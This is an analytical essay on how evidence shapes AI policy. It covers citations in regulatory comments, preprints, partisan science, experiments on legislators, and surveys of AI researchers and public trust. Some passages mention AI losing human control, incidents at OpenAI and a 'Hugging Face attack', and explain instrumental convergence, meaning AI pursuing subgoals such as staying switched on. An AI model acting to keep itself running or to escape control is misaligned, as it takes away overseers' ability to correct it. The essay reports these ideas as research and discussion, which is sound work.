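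AI firms cite less in their comments than every other group except individuals. This somewhat surprising result is good evidence against one form of regulatory capture, in which firms pack their comments with technical literature.

It is weaker evidence against what Wagner described, because she was concerned with volume, which the regression controls for. In it, doubling a comment's length is associated with about 2.4 times as many citations, so a firm that writes twice as much as a university supplies about as many sources. Research on other subjects suggests that volume matters. Rossi and Stack (2023) write that industry and trade-group comments often dwarf the substantive ones from non-governmental organisations. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe organised interests filing massive comments that seem aimed at "packing the record" for a later lawsuit. Some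 of that material would be in the extra attachments, which Tran and colleagues left out.

Citation counts also miss information that only a developer has. A company that reports its own unpublished test results has nothing to cite, but such data may be what officials want most. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A firm can also mislead an agency by leaving things out. Counting citations would not have revealed the losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators but had not made public.

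Comments are only one way to influence an agency, and probably not a large company's first choice. Tran and colleagues say that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, so they limit their conclusion to comments "alone". They also think that firms' thin citations conflict with industry's calls for evidence-based policy. This is a fair point about the industry as a whole, but the study doesn't show that the firms with thin citations made those calls.

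### Who cites themselves

An earlier study of the food industry's submissions on public health found that companies cited their own evidence more than other commenters did. Tran and colleagues expected the same from AI companies but didn't find it. About half of business comments cite the company's own work, but many comments from other groups also cite the commenter's own work, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

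Only 38 commenters, or 5% of the total, account for 54.8% of all self-citations. They are 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade groups. Organisations of the same type differ widely in how much they cite themselves, even after adjusting for comment length and total citations, though some of the 38 may simply write long comments on many dockets. An official worried about one-sided evidence would therefore learn more from checking who wrote the cited sources than whether the comment came from a company.

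Self-citation isn't necessarily a fault, since an organisation may have done the only study on a question. The measure is also rough. It counts any cited paper with an author from the commenter's institution, so a law professor who cites an unconnected computer scientist at the same university is counted as self-citing. This probably partly explains why universities have the highest self-citation rate for research, at 40.3% of the works they cite, against 15.6% for business. (The paper's discussion section says that businesses cite their own research most often, but its table contradicts this.) The researchers also classified organisations by their main activity, so a non-profit institute funded by an AI developer could count as civil society, and its citations of the developer's research would not count as self-citation.

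Businesses do stand out for citing their own research that had not been peer reviewed. Such work makes up 64.1% of their self-citations, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers present the finding as a lead for further study. It is worth following up because an agency reading such a paper may be relying on a company's account of its own technology before any independent reviewer has checked it.

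### Preprints as policy evidence

Preprints, which are research papers made public before peer review, make up 41.9% of the citations to research in the AI comments. The share runs from 26.4% for trade groups to 51.0% for civil society groups, but these differences come mostly from individual organisations rather than the type of organisation. By the time of the study, 43.5% of the cited preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more will, since many are recent.

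Tran and colleagues note that this figure nearly matches one from a 2025 paper by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne. They summarise that paper as showing that citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The match is probably a coincidence, because Suh and Byrne seem to use the same measure as an earlier version of the research, which counts academic papers and explicitly excludes official policy documents. That version, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), finds that the share of papers citing at least one preprint from the largest preprint server rose between 2015 and 2024 from 2.8% to 37.8% in the United States and from 4.8% to 38.4% in Europe.

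In Suh and colleagues' measure, a paper with one preprint among 60 references counts fully, while Tran and colleagues would count it as one citation in 60. Suh and colleagues also found their papers by searching for "AI" and "policy". In AI research, "policy" also means the rule a system uses to choose its actions, so the search may have picked up technical papers unrelated to government. Their results are decent evidence that academics have become comfortable citing preprints, but they don't show what governments cite.

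Whether officials should accept preprints depends on the alternative. Peer review can take six months to two years, according to research that Suh and colleagues cite. AI is improving so quickly that an agency that insisted on peer review would mostly read about obsolete systems. But mistakes in a preprint can reach the docket before anyone catches them.

Whether others can check a result may be a better test than whether it was peer-reviewed. President Trump's 2025 order on "gold standard science" directs agencies to rely on science that is reproducible and transparent. A preprint with public code and data could meet that standard more easily than a peer-reviewed paper about a model that outsiders cannot use.

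Congressional committees have rarely cited preprints. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) found in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* that preprints made up about 1% to 3% of the papers that only one party's committees or think tanks cited. The committee and think tank documents cover every subject and end in 2021, so the contrast with the AI comments has more to do with the field and the period than with legislators' standards.

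### Different parties, different science

Furnas and colleagues studied 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. They matched the references in these documents to a database of scientific publications. Only 5% to 6% of the cited papers had citations from both sides.

That number overstates the divide, because many of the papers have only one citation and so could not have been cited by both parties. The researchers therefore shuffled the citations to see how much overlap there would be if party made no difference, and got 12% to 13%. Among papers with at least two citations from congressional documents, both parties had cited 31.1%, against an expected 58.7%. The parties therefore still share only about half as much science as they would by chance.

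The parties also differ in how much science they cite. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control, and left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times over the next two-year Congress. This comparison is more convincing than the others because it follows the same committee over time.

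Part of the difference could come from the parties working on different problems. The researchers tested this by matching documents with nearly identical titles, and the overlap in citations stayed low. In one pair on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute mostly cited research on how an increase affects income distribution, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute mostly cited research on jobs. The two documents cited 62 papers between them and had one in common. Both sets of papers are relevant to setting a minimum wage.

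Trust in scientists may explain some of this. In a survey of about 3,500 people who work in and around American government, 96.0% of Democrats and 63.7% of Republicans at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge. But scientists are mostly Democrats, and may study more of what Democratic politicians want to cite. Hearing documents also include witnesses' written statements, so many citations reflect whom a committee invited rather than what its members had read. A party that cites less science doesn't necessarily use less evidence of other kinds.

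The data stop before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether AI follows the pattern, but a follow-up gives some reason to expect that it will. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that computer science had only 20% to 25% of the shared citations expected by chance, compared with about half in economics. Papers that both parties cite also tend to be older and are less often preprints, whereas frontier AI research is mostly new and much of it is in preprints.

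Politicians can still reach similar views without relying on the same sources. Senator Hawley and Representative Subramanyam, from opposite parties, both responded to the Hugging Face attack by demanding more information from AI companies. Both parties may accept a public incident more readily than research, because neither has to trust the other's experts to believe it happened.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

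Tran and colleagues interpret their counts using a distinction from *The Honest Broker* (2007) by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. An issue advocate uses evidence to steer a decision-maker towards one policy, while an honest broker sets out the available policies and what is known about each. Pielke also described a science arbiter, who answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others. He objected to scientists presenting advocacy as neutral advice, but not to advocacy itself.

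Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many sources of every type. They place universities and government bodies closer to science arbiters, and they consider how little businesses cite "clear evidence" of issue advocacy.

Citation counts can't support these labels, because Pielke's distinction depends on which policies a comment presents, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't record this. Judged by the counts, a campaign group that cited 30 sources of every type in support of a single ban would look like an honest broker, while a company that described four possible rules fairly but cited only two websites would not. The think tanks' papers on the minimum wage show that a well-referenced document can easily be one-sided.

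Few people write to an agency to present every option impartially, so most of these commenters are probably advocates of some kind. The agency can still get a broad view if the advocates disagree with one another and each supplies good evidence. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to read the comments and record what each recommends and whether it cites any sources that count against its recommendation. The researchers could start with the sentences containing the citations, which they already have.

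### What agencies do with comments

An agency can cite a comment without being persuaded by it. Tran and colleagues report the results of Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the rule's binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

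Love's explanation is that agencies write for the judges who may later review the rule. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, in the Yale Law Journal, describes how courts have long required agencies to respond to comments. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court recast this requirement as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency that ignores a serious objection risks losing in court, so it has good reason to cite the objection and explain why it disagrees. Well-resourced groups are the most likely to sue, which would explain why agencies so often address their objections but reject them.

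This makes citations by agencies hard to interpret. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) uses them to measure how responsive the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, is to members of Congress. Kinnard finds that the SEC responded more to higher-quality comments than to powerful members such as committee chairs. But if Love's finding holds for the SEC too, many of those responses were refusals.

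Comments sometimes change rules. An older study from the Mercatus Center, *When Will They Listen?*, examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a different policy. Objections to a rule's legal basis got much more detailed replies than other comments but rarely changed the policy.

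Commenters can also influence a rule in ways that its final text doesn't show. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* describes research that compares commenters' positions with what the SEC decided. Retail investors' positions matched the outcome much better on provisions that the SEC dropped than on those it adopted. Dropping a provision is often easier than rewriting it, so commenters may have more power to block provisions than to shape them. The comparison can't show that the SEC acted because of the comments, since it may already have had the same doubts.

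Tran and colleagues couldn't make such a comparison, because many of the dockets they studied have not led to a rule. They know that a source was in the file, but not whether an official opened it, believed it or gave it weight in a decision. Congress is even harder to study this way, because legislators have no duty to answer the evidence they receive. Finding out whether evidence influences legislators requires giving them different information and comparing what they do, which some researchers have tried.

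## How legislators respond to information about AI

In late 2021 a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States to invite them to a webinar on AI policy. The emails were part of a field experiment by two political scientists, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. They prepared six versions and randomly assigned one to each legislator, so they could attribute differences in response to differences between the versions.

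Some legislators got an email with a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software, or an account of growing competition between the United States and China. Others got neutral facts about AI and a fact sheet. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each kind of email came in two framings, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

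Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and narratives raised it by 34%. Engagement meant clicking on a link to further material, or registering for or attending a webinar, so an office that opened a link and closed it within seconds would count as engaged. They did not measure whether legislators' views changed, and the person clicking may often have been an assistant.

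The percentages are relative, so the absolute effects may be small. If 5% of offices had engaged with the control email (an invented figure), 6.4% would have engaged with expert information and 6.7% with a narrative. If each kind of email went to a third of the offices, that difference would be about seven offices out of 2,400, which could easily be chance. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two worked equally well, and their summary for general readers gives 30% for narratives, which is even closer to the figure for expert information.

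The control email contained little about AI, so the experiment mainly shows that offices prefer material on the subject to a description of the sender. A harder test is to send the same material with and without a story. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five such trials on substance use, each with 5,946 to 11,212 emails. In the first two, offices clicked on the fact sheet more when the sender told a story about their own experience or motives. In later trials, when the sender told somebody else's story, offices clicked and replied less. The think tank's story was about Williams rather than its own experience, so adding it to a fact sheet might not have helped.

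Ethical framings did as well as economic ones in both parties. Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more, although legislatures with few staff have the most to gain from outside help. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more, which suggests the same emails would do less well now that AI is no longer new to most legislatures. The experiment ran a year before ChatGPT's release, and its example stories were about a wrongful arrest and rivalry with China. It did not test how legislators respond to a warning that AI could escape human control.

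### Briefings and the people who give them

Cosponsoring a bill commits a legislator more than clicking on a link does, because it is public and can lose them votes. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used cosponsorship to measure the effect of briefings in a Southern state legislature. A staffer for its Veterans Caucus, an informal group of legislators, briefed legislators on bills to help veterans. The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills, and each legislator heard about four bills picked at random. One bill would have let students training as military officers keep a state scholarship for longer. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in their briefings and 8.1% of the others, or about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed on a bill.

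One bill had drafting flaws, and the staffer's briefing on it was critical. Legislators who heard the briefing were less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill. This is only one bill, but it is good evidence that the briefing's content mattered, because merely drawing attention to the bill should have raised support.

The information mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to favour a bill and left the others unconvinced, so legislators' positions matched their existing leanings more closely instead of converging. This is some reason to doubt that better evidence will produce agreement about AI, especially as it happened on veterans' bills, which hardly anyone opposed openly.

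Zelizer was himself the staffer who held the meetings. He explains in an interview for Grossmann (2022), *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that he did so while working for the caucus as an unpaid intern. He knew what he hoped to find, which may have affected how he briefed people, but he could not have misjudged the results because cosponsorship is on the record.

The messenger seems to matter as well. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no sign that the lobbyists' information raised support for their causes. In three of the experiments the lobbyists emailed their material, which some offices probably ignored. In the other, a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature met legislators face to face, while a caucus staffer gave the same information to different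 legislators. The staffer raised support by about four percentage points, after adjustment for the bills each group heard about, while the veteran had no detectable effect.

Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff are more credible than outside advocates. That is plausible, but they compared one advocate with one staffer, each with fewer than 30 legislators, so personal manner could explain part of the difference.

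Briefings can also influence legislators who did not attend them. Legislators in this state shared offices, and Zelizer used this in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* to measure how much they influenced one another. A briefing's effect on an office-mate was about 60% as large as its effect on the legislator who received it. Zelizer told Grossmann that he would expect much less influence between legislators on contested or prominent issues, because they already know more about them.

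State legislators share some information about AI within their own party. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private group called "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic state lawmakers exchange bill language and notes on industry lobbying. A good briefing could spread quickly through such a group without reaching Republicans.

### From research findings to policy

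Even cosponsoring a bill is only a statement of support. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested whether research changes what governments do. At a convention in Brazil, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points, but only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised it by about four points on average.

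Reminder letters are close to an ideal case for evidence-based policy because they are cheap, simple and well tested, and Brazilian mayors have considerable power to act alone. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

A separate experiment measured what 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, believed about programmes for young children. On average, they gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn a study's result, and then moved their estimates towards it. They gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter did not change their estimates.

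Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, examined more closely how people use a study's result. In the standard model, Bayesian updating, a reader gives a new result the weight v / (v + s). Here v is the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the reader's existing belief, and s is the variance of the study's estimate. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise test scores by 3 points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds a gain of 5 points. If the study's variance is 1, the result gets a weight of 4/5 and the official should expect a gain of 4.6 points. If the study's variance is 16, the weight is 1/5 and the official should expect a gain of 3.4 points.

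Vivalt and Coville found that people adjusted too little for this difference. Their 162 participants were government officials, aid staff and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They also gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. Together, the two biases could lead someone to expect almost 10% more from a programme than an ideal reasoner would, and to be overconfident in that estimate. Officials knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but began with higher and more confident expectations. Researchers were no better at updating their expectations.

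Participants paid more attention to precision when they saw a study's sample size instead of its confidence interval, the usual way to show uncertainty. Showing sample sizes would help less with AI, because much of the doubt about a safety test is whether it resembles real use, and a larger sample doesn't settle that. The preference for good news is also hard to apply to warnings. The experiment concerned programmes that officials might run, so it is better evidence of how they would judge a proposed safeguard than of how they would judge the danger.

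### What turns AI into a party issue

None of these experiments concerned an issue that strongly divided the parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how AI policy becomes partisan, using a survey of state legislators and the history of AI laws in three states. They sent the survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, as a follow-up to the email experiment. Only 129 replied, from 44 states, and none were from California or Texas.

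Asked whether to start regulating AI now or wait, 65% of respondents chose now, with no significant difference between the parties. In both parties, at least 70% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more on how to respond, with 67% of Democrats preferring formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The sample had only about 43 Democrats, so it could easily have missed moderate party differences.

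Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can divide legislators along party lines: how they define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy area the issue becomes attached to. The laws they studied illustrate these factors.

| Measure | Main requirement | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Open the tools' documents to public inspection | Unanimously in favour |
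| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of job interviews | Tell candidates and get their consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment on AI in hiring | Report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: AI in insurance pricing | Insurers test their systems and report the results | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Pause new purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

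Idaho's bill would originally have required proof that bail software was free of bias. Some supporters argued that such tools let in racial bias. A representative of the state's defence lawyers replied that the existing bail system was already unfair and that bias in the software was "a theoretical potential problem". Members of Congress have described catastrophic risks from AI in similar terms. Supporters of the Idaho bill then changed their argument, saying that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. They dropped the requirement for proof, and the bill passed without opposition.

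The new argument needed much less evidence, because legislators who disagreed about whether the software was biased could still agree that they couldn't inspect it. California's disclosure law for frontier AI avoids a harder dispute in a similar way. But the agreement may not last once the disclosed documents show something, because the parties will then have to decide what to do about it.

Financial interests also influenced the Idaho bill. The bail insurance industry, which stood to lose business if the software led courts to release more people without bail, helped draft it. Concrete experience also mattered to some legislators who had opposed the bill. They took an interest when a civil liberties advocate described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

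In Colorado, both the vote and the mix of witnesses changed between 2021 and 2022. At the 2021 insurance hearings, ten insurance associations and their allies opposed twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. The following year, six academics supported restrictions on facial recognition, and only two witnesses spoke against the bill. Jacobson and colleagues think academics can help keep an issue bipartisan. In their survey, both parties ranked academics second, on average, among seven sources to consult on AI's ethical and social effects. But the 2022 bill dealt with government use of AI, and a representative of the state's police chiefs also wanted a pause, so we can't tell how much difference the academics made.

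In the survey, Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did, while Democrats ranked intergovernmental bodies significantly higher. The parties in Congress already cite mostly different science, and given these rankings, they would probably also react differently to a safety claim from OpenAI or the UN's scientific panel, even if the evidence were identical.

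These cases cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because of party conflict. They also come from a period when few AI companies had organised lobbying in the states. Jacobson and colleagues think there has been less opportunity for cooperation since then, as lobbying has become better coordinated and legislators have moved from light rules to stronger ones. The political scientist interviewed in Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy* also finds that party alignment affects which states adopt consumer protection laws on AI.

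### Does public discussion reach Congress?

Legislators also notice what the public is talking about. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared 4.9 million public tweets tagged #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. In weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress tweeted about AI 22% more than their weekly average, or only about one and a half extra tweets. A one-standard-deviation increase in tweeting by Congress was associated with a rise of only about 2% in public tweets, which suggests that attention moved mainly from the public to Congress. However, a news event could have prompted both, and Schiff cautions against treating the result as proof of causation.

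Schiff also sorted the tweets by topic. More public discussion of AI and innovation was associated with 20% more tweets from Congress on that topic. The figures were 13% for ethics and 4% for international competition, and either could be due to chance. Schiff concludes that only public discussion of AI's economic side influences Congress. This is too strong, because the estimates for innovation and ethics are too imprecise to show a difference between the two topics.

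The share of Congress's AI tweets that were about ethics rose from almost none to about half. In the public's tweets tagged #AI, the share rose only from about 5% to 8%, so those tweets probably weren't what drew Congress to the subject. People who use the tag are also a poor sample of voters. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) describes a study of state legislatures in which politically engaged partisans influenced what legislators paid attention to more than other constituents did. Concern among a party's active supporters may therefore move its legislators more than a general rise in worry about AI.

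### What could hold for frontier AI

Zelizer's briefings are most likely to influence legislators on technical provisions that few voters or donors have views on, such as what a company must include in an incident report. They are less likely to change a legislator's position on whether to regulate AI companies at all, because a one-page report can do little to offset pressure from political spending. Axios reports that groups favouring lighter regulation are spending record amounts against state candidates who want tougher rules.

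Legislators would also have more trouble finding a staffer they could trust on frontier AI. Anyone with the state code and a budget estimate could check most claims about a veterans' bill, but a staffer briefing legislators on a frontier model would usually have to rely on the developer's account of its own tests. If legislators trust staff more than lobbyists, a company's claims could become more persuasive because a staffer repeats them.

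The Brazilian result applies best to cheap, simple measures, such as a standard form for reporting incidents. But the mayors heard about studies showing that the letters worked, and no comparable trials show that a reporting rule prevents an AI catastrophe. The neglect of uncertainty is the finding most likely to carry over to AI, because both researchers and officials neglected it, and officials reading about AI are often given a single striking number.

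The direct evidence on how legislators respond to information about AI comes from the United States, mostly from state legislatures. The results may not carry over to Britain, where party leaders largely control how members of parliament vote and the government writes most laws. Persuading one backbencher there would achieve less than persuading a minister or the civil servants who prepare a bill. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws before parliament and national governments amend them, so the officials who draft a proposal may be a more important audience than the legislators who vote on it. The officials Vivalt and Coville studied are more like the people who prepare these laws than American state legislators are, but those officials were judging development programmes.

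## What surveys show about expert opinion and public trust

Legislators and journalists who can't judge the evidence on frontier AI themselves often ask what most experts think. People on both sides of the argument cite surveys of AI researchers, but the results seem to conflict. In one survey, half the researchers gave AI at least a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. In another, about 3% named that kind of risk when asked what worried them most.

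### Three surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran the first of these surveys in late 2023. It invited about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and 2,778 answered. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the respondents said 5% or more. Still, about two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

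The AI Impacts team asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median answer rose from 5% to 10%, which is inconsistent as a probability because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of progress. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but the date moved to 2116 when the question was about every occupation. The 5% figure is therefore best read as "small but not negligible" rather than as a measurement.

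University College London researchers asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the results for 3,718 answers, which Karanam and her colleagues sorted by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk ranked behind hype, in sixteenth place with 3.4%.

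No single worry was very common in this survey, so 3.4% is less unusual than it sounds. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, but someone who fears losing control of AI could fall into any of the three categories, depending on their wording. Because an answer could count in more than one category, the three together cover at most 8.4% of answers. That maximum is still a small minority, but more than twice 3.4%.

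The third survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), is much smaller. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. Participants rated how much they agreed with nine statements.

| Survey | What researchers answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
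| Karanam | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% agreed |

The two percentages add up to 120, so at least a fifth of Field's participants must have agreed with both statements. A researcher could, without contradiction, put the chance of extinction at 5%, worry most about the fraud and misinformation that already exist, want colleagues to take catastrophe seriously, and think that newspapers exaggerate it. Two rows of the table would then count that researcher as alarmed, and the other two would not.

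Karanam asks in her title whether AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and answers in her subtitle that the survey "suggests not". But the survey asked for respondents' greatest worry, and those who named something else may also be concerned about existential risk. The results can show a government which problems researchers want it to work on first, but to decide whether to prepare for a catastrophe it needs a probability, which researchers are especially bad at estimating.

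### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Some researchers whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey objected to the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that some asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

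Others criticized the sample. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She didn't answer her own invitation, and suspected that people with less email or a stronger wish to be heard were more likely to respond. About 86% of those invited did not answer, and the survey can't show whether they were less worried than those who did or just busier.

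Critics also suspected that AI Impacts' funding had influenced the survey questions. The group has received money from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that such criticism was "probably hard to head off", but that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people think. She also said that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. After an earlier complaint about low numbers of respondents, her team had already invited more people from more conferences.

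The survey's funding is a reason to read its questions carefully, but anyone can read them, and who paid for a question doesn't change whether it is loaded. The complaint about wording is better supported, because the survey's results show how much wording matters. An open question can instead understate concern, because people may leave out a risk they take seriously if something else comes to mind first.

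Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before answering, and nobody asks them to justify their numbers. This is his most serious criticism, and it applies to all such surveys. The surveys are good evidence that worry about catastrophe isn't confined to a fringe of the field, but weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. All three predate the Hugging Face attack.

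### Does knowing more make experts worry more?

Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. Their answers formed two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. Participants who knew less about AI safety research were more likely to see AI as a tool. Most participants (63%) had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal is. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

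The data fit that explanation only loosely. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Field recruited most of the survey's safety researchers through the fellowship that funded the study. Safety researchers were only about 9% of the sample, but they knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they could account for much of the correlation.

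A small experiment in the same survey tested whether reading a short text changes experts' minds. Field randomly gave each participant one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

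Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews resist change. But only 87 participants continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a comparison of two texts would usually miss a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations. Very few five-minute readings have an effect that large, so the experiment rules out little besides dramatic changes of view. Larger experiments on persuasion have mostly used members of the public.

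### How the public rates AI scientists

Citizens depend on experts even more than legislators do, so it matters what they think of them. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They used panels of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults, recruited by random sampling, and a scale with five factors:

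- Credibility is whether scientists seem competent and trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- Prudence covers whether they avoid cutting corners and creating unintended consequences.
- Unbiasedness is whether they keep their own biases out of their conclusions.
- Self-correction is whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility for them and prevent fraud.
- Benefit is whether their work helps the country and the respondent.

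Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. In the selection below, a higher score is always more favourable.

| Statement about scientists | AI, 2025 | Climate, 2023 | In general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Catch mistakes | 3.22 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
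| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |

AI scientists had the lowest overall rating of the three groups. Walter and colleagues attribute this mainly to unintended consequences, where AI scientists got their lowest score, but that explains only part of the low rating. AI scientists scored 0.52 points lower than scientists in general on unintended consequences, 0.59 lower on trustworthiness and 0.54 lower on personal benefit, but only 0.26 lower on competence. Americans seem fairly sure that AI scientists are competent, but much less sure that their motives are good. If so, demonstrating more technical skill would do little to increase their epistemic authority.

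The survey asked about "AI scientists" without saying where they work. Some respondents may have pictured a professor and others a technology executive, which could explain some of the distrust.

Views of AI scientists were also much less tied to politics than views of climate scientists or scientists in general. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and scientists in general 0.85 points higher. For AI scientists, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists and 2% in views of AI scientists in 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter said that AI had not been politicised, "at least not yet".

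Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, so the total alone doesn't show this change. These figures measure confidence in the technology, and confidence in the scientists could differ. Majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation, including 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

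### Trust in companies and government

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% said they had no trust at all in them, 29% said not much, and 3% said a lot. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general and found that 27% trusted them to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

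People can distrust executives and still believe some of what they say. In a September poll for Politico, about half of Americans thought AI executives sincerely believed their own warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's Turkish-language report *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. A warning from someone who profits from the product may be more believable than a reassurance because it seems to go against the speaker's interests, although the 26% evidently think it serves them.

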